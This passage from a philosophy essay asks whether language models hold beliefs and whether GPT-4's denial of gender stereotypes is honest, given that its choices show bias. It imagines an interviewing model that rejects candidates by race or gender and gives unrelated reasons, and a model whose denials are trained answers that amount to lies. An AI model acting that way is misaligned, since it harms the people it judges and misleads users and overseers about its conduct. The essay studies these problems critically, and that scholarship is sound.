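All of this assumes that a language model can believe something. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) finds it natural to speak loosely of a chatbot's beliefs but urges caution, because such a system doesn't inhabit the world its users share. He thinks less caution is needed as systems gain vision, the ability to run programs or search the web, and finally a body. *Are language models rational?* (2024) raises a different problem, which is that a model may represent the world without believing anything. A false belief is defective as a belief, but not every representation is supposed to be true.

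Others find the case against belief weaker. Herrmann and Levinstein distinguish a system's goal from how it achieves that goal, in reply to the familiar objection that a model "only" predicts the next word. Evolution, for example, selected people for having descendants, and people came to track the truth in the process. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet key conditions of the main theories of representation. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, criticize arguments meant to debunk the idea that models have minds.

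Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a skeptic could accept all their results and still deny that models believe anything. On that view, GPT-4 resembles Juliet only in behavior and cannot have an in-between belief or a hidden prejudice. The experiments would still be worth running, because a company needs to know whether fixing a model's answers in one task will fix its decisions in another.

### Is the model's statement honest?

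The accounts also differ on whether GPT-4 is being honest when it rejects "women are bad at managing people". The verdicts below are extrapolations, since the accounts were written about people.

On Gendler's account, the statement would be honest, provided the model has beliefs at all, because it would express what the model believes and the workshop choices would not. On the fragmentationist account, the statement would accurately report the information the model uses when someone asks its opinion, but it would mislead anyone who took it to cover every task.

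Whether GPT-4 can be sincere depends on which of Schwitzgebel's two sketches of sincerity we use. In the first, a sincere speaker must judge that what she says is true. If Schwitzgebel means a judgment that occurs at a particular moment, GPT-4 may not qualify, especially if the judgment must be conscious. In the second, sincerity requires only some of the tendencies that go with belief, so GPT-4 might qualify by giving the same answer in different conversations and defending it.

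Mandelbaum's account is the most worrying for anyone who relies on the model. Juliet can be sincere because her racist belief is unconscious and she consciously judges that it is false. If a model stored only the claim that men are better managers and denied it because training had rewarded the denial, its denial would look more like a lie. It would look less like one if the model had also stored the egalitarian claim. Probes might distinguish these cases, which is one reason Herrmann and Levinstein want to measure beliefs. They imagine a model that interviews job candidates, rejects some because of their race or gender, and gives unrelated reasons.

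If models have no beliefs, GPT-4's statement "Women are not bad at managing people" is neither honest nor dishonest, but we can still ask whether it is true and whether it helps users predict what the model will do. The statement is true, but a user could easily infer from it that GPT-4 treats men and women equally, which is false.

Researchers can check a model's statements about itself without deciding whether it has beliefs. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) have models choose between two profiles. They then compare the attribute that a model reports as most important with the one inferred from its choices. The same method could test whether the reasons a model gives for choosing Ben are the ones that affect its choice.

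Whether a model identifies its own bias also depends on how it is asked. When Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 review its own biased responses, it mostly failed to identify the bias. But *Could you be wrong* (2025) reports that after ChatGPT completed the word association task, the user asked how it might be wrong, and it immediately pointed out the bias in its associations and explained where the bias came from.
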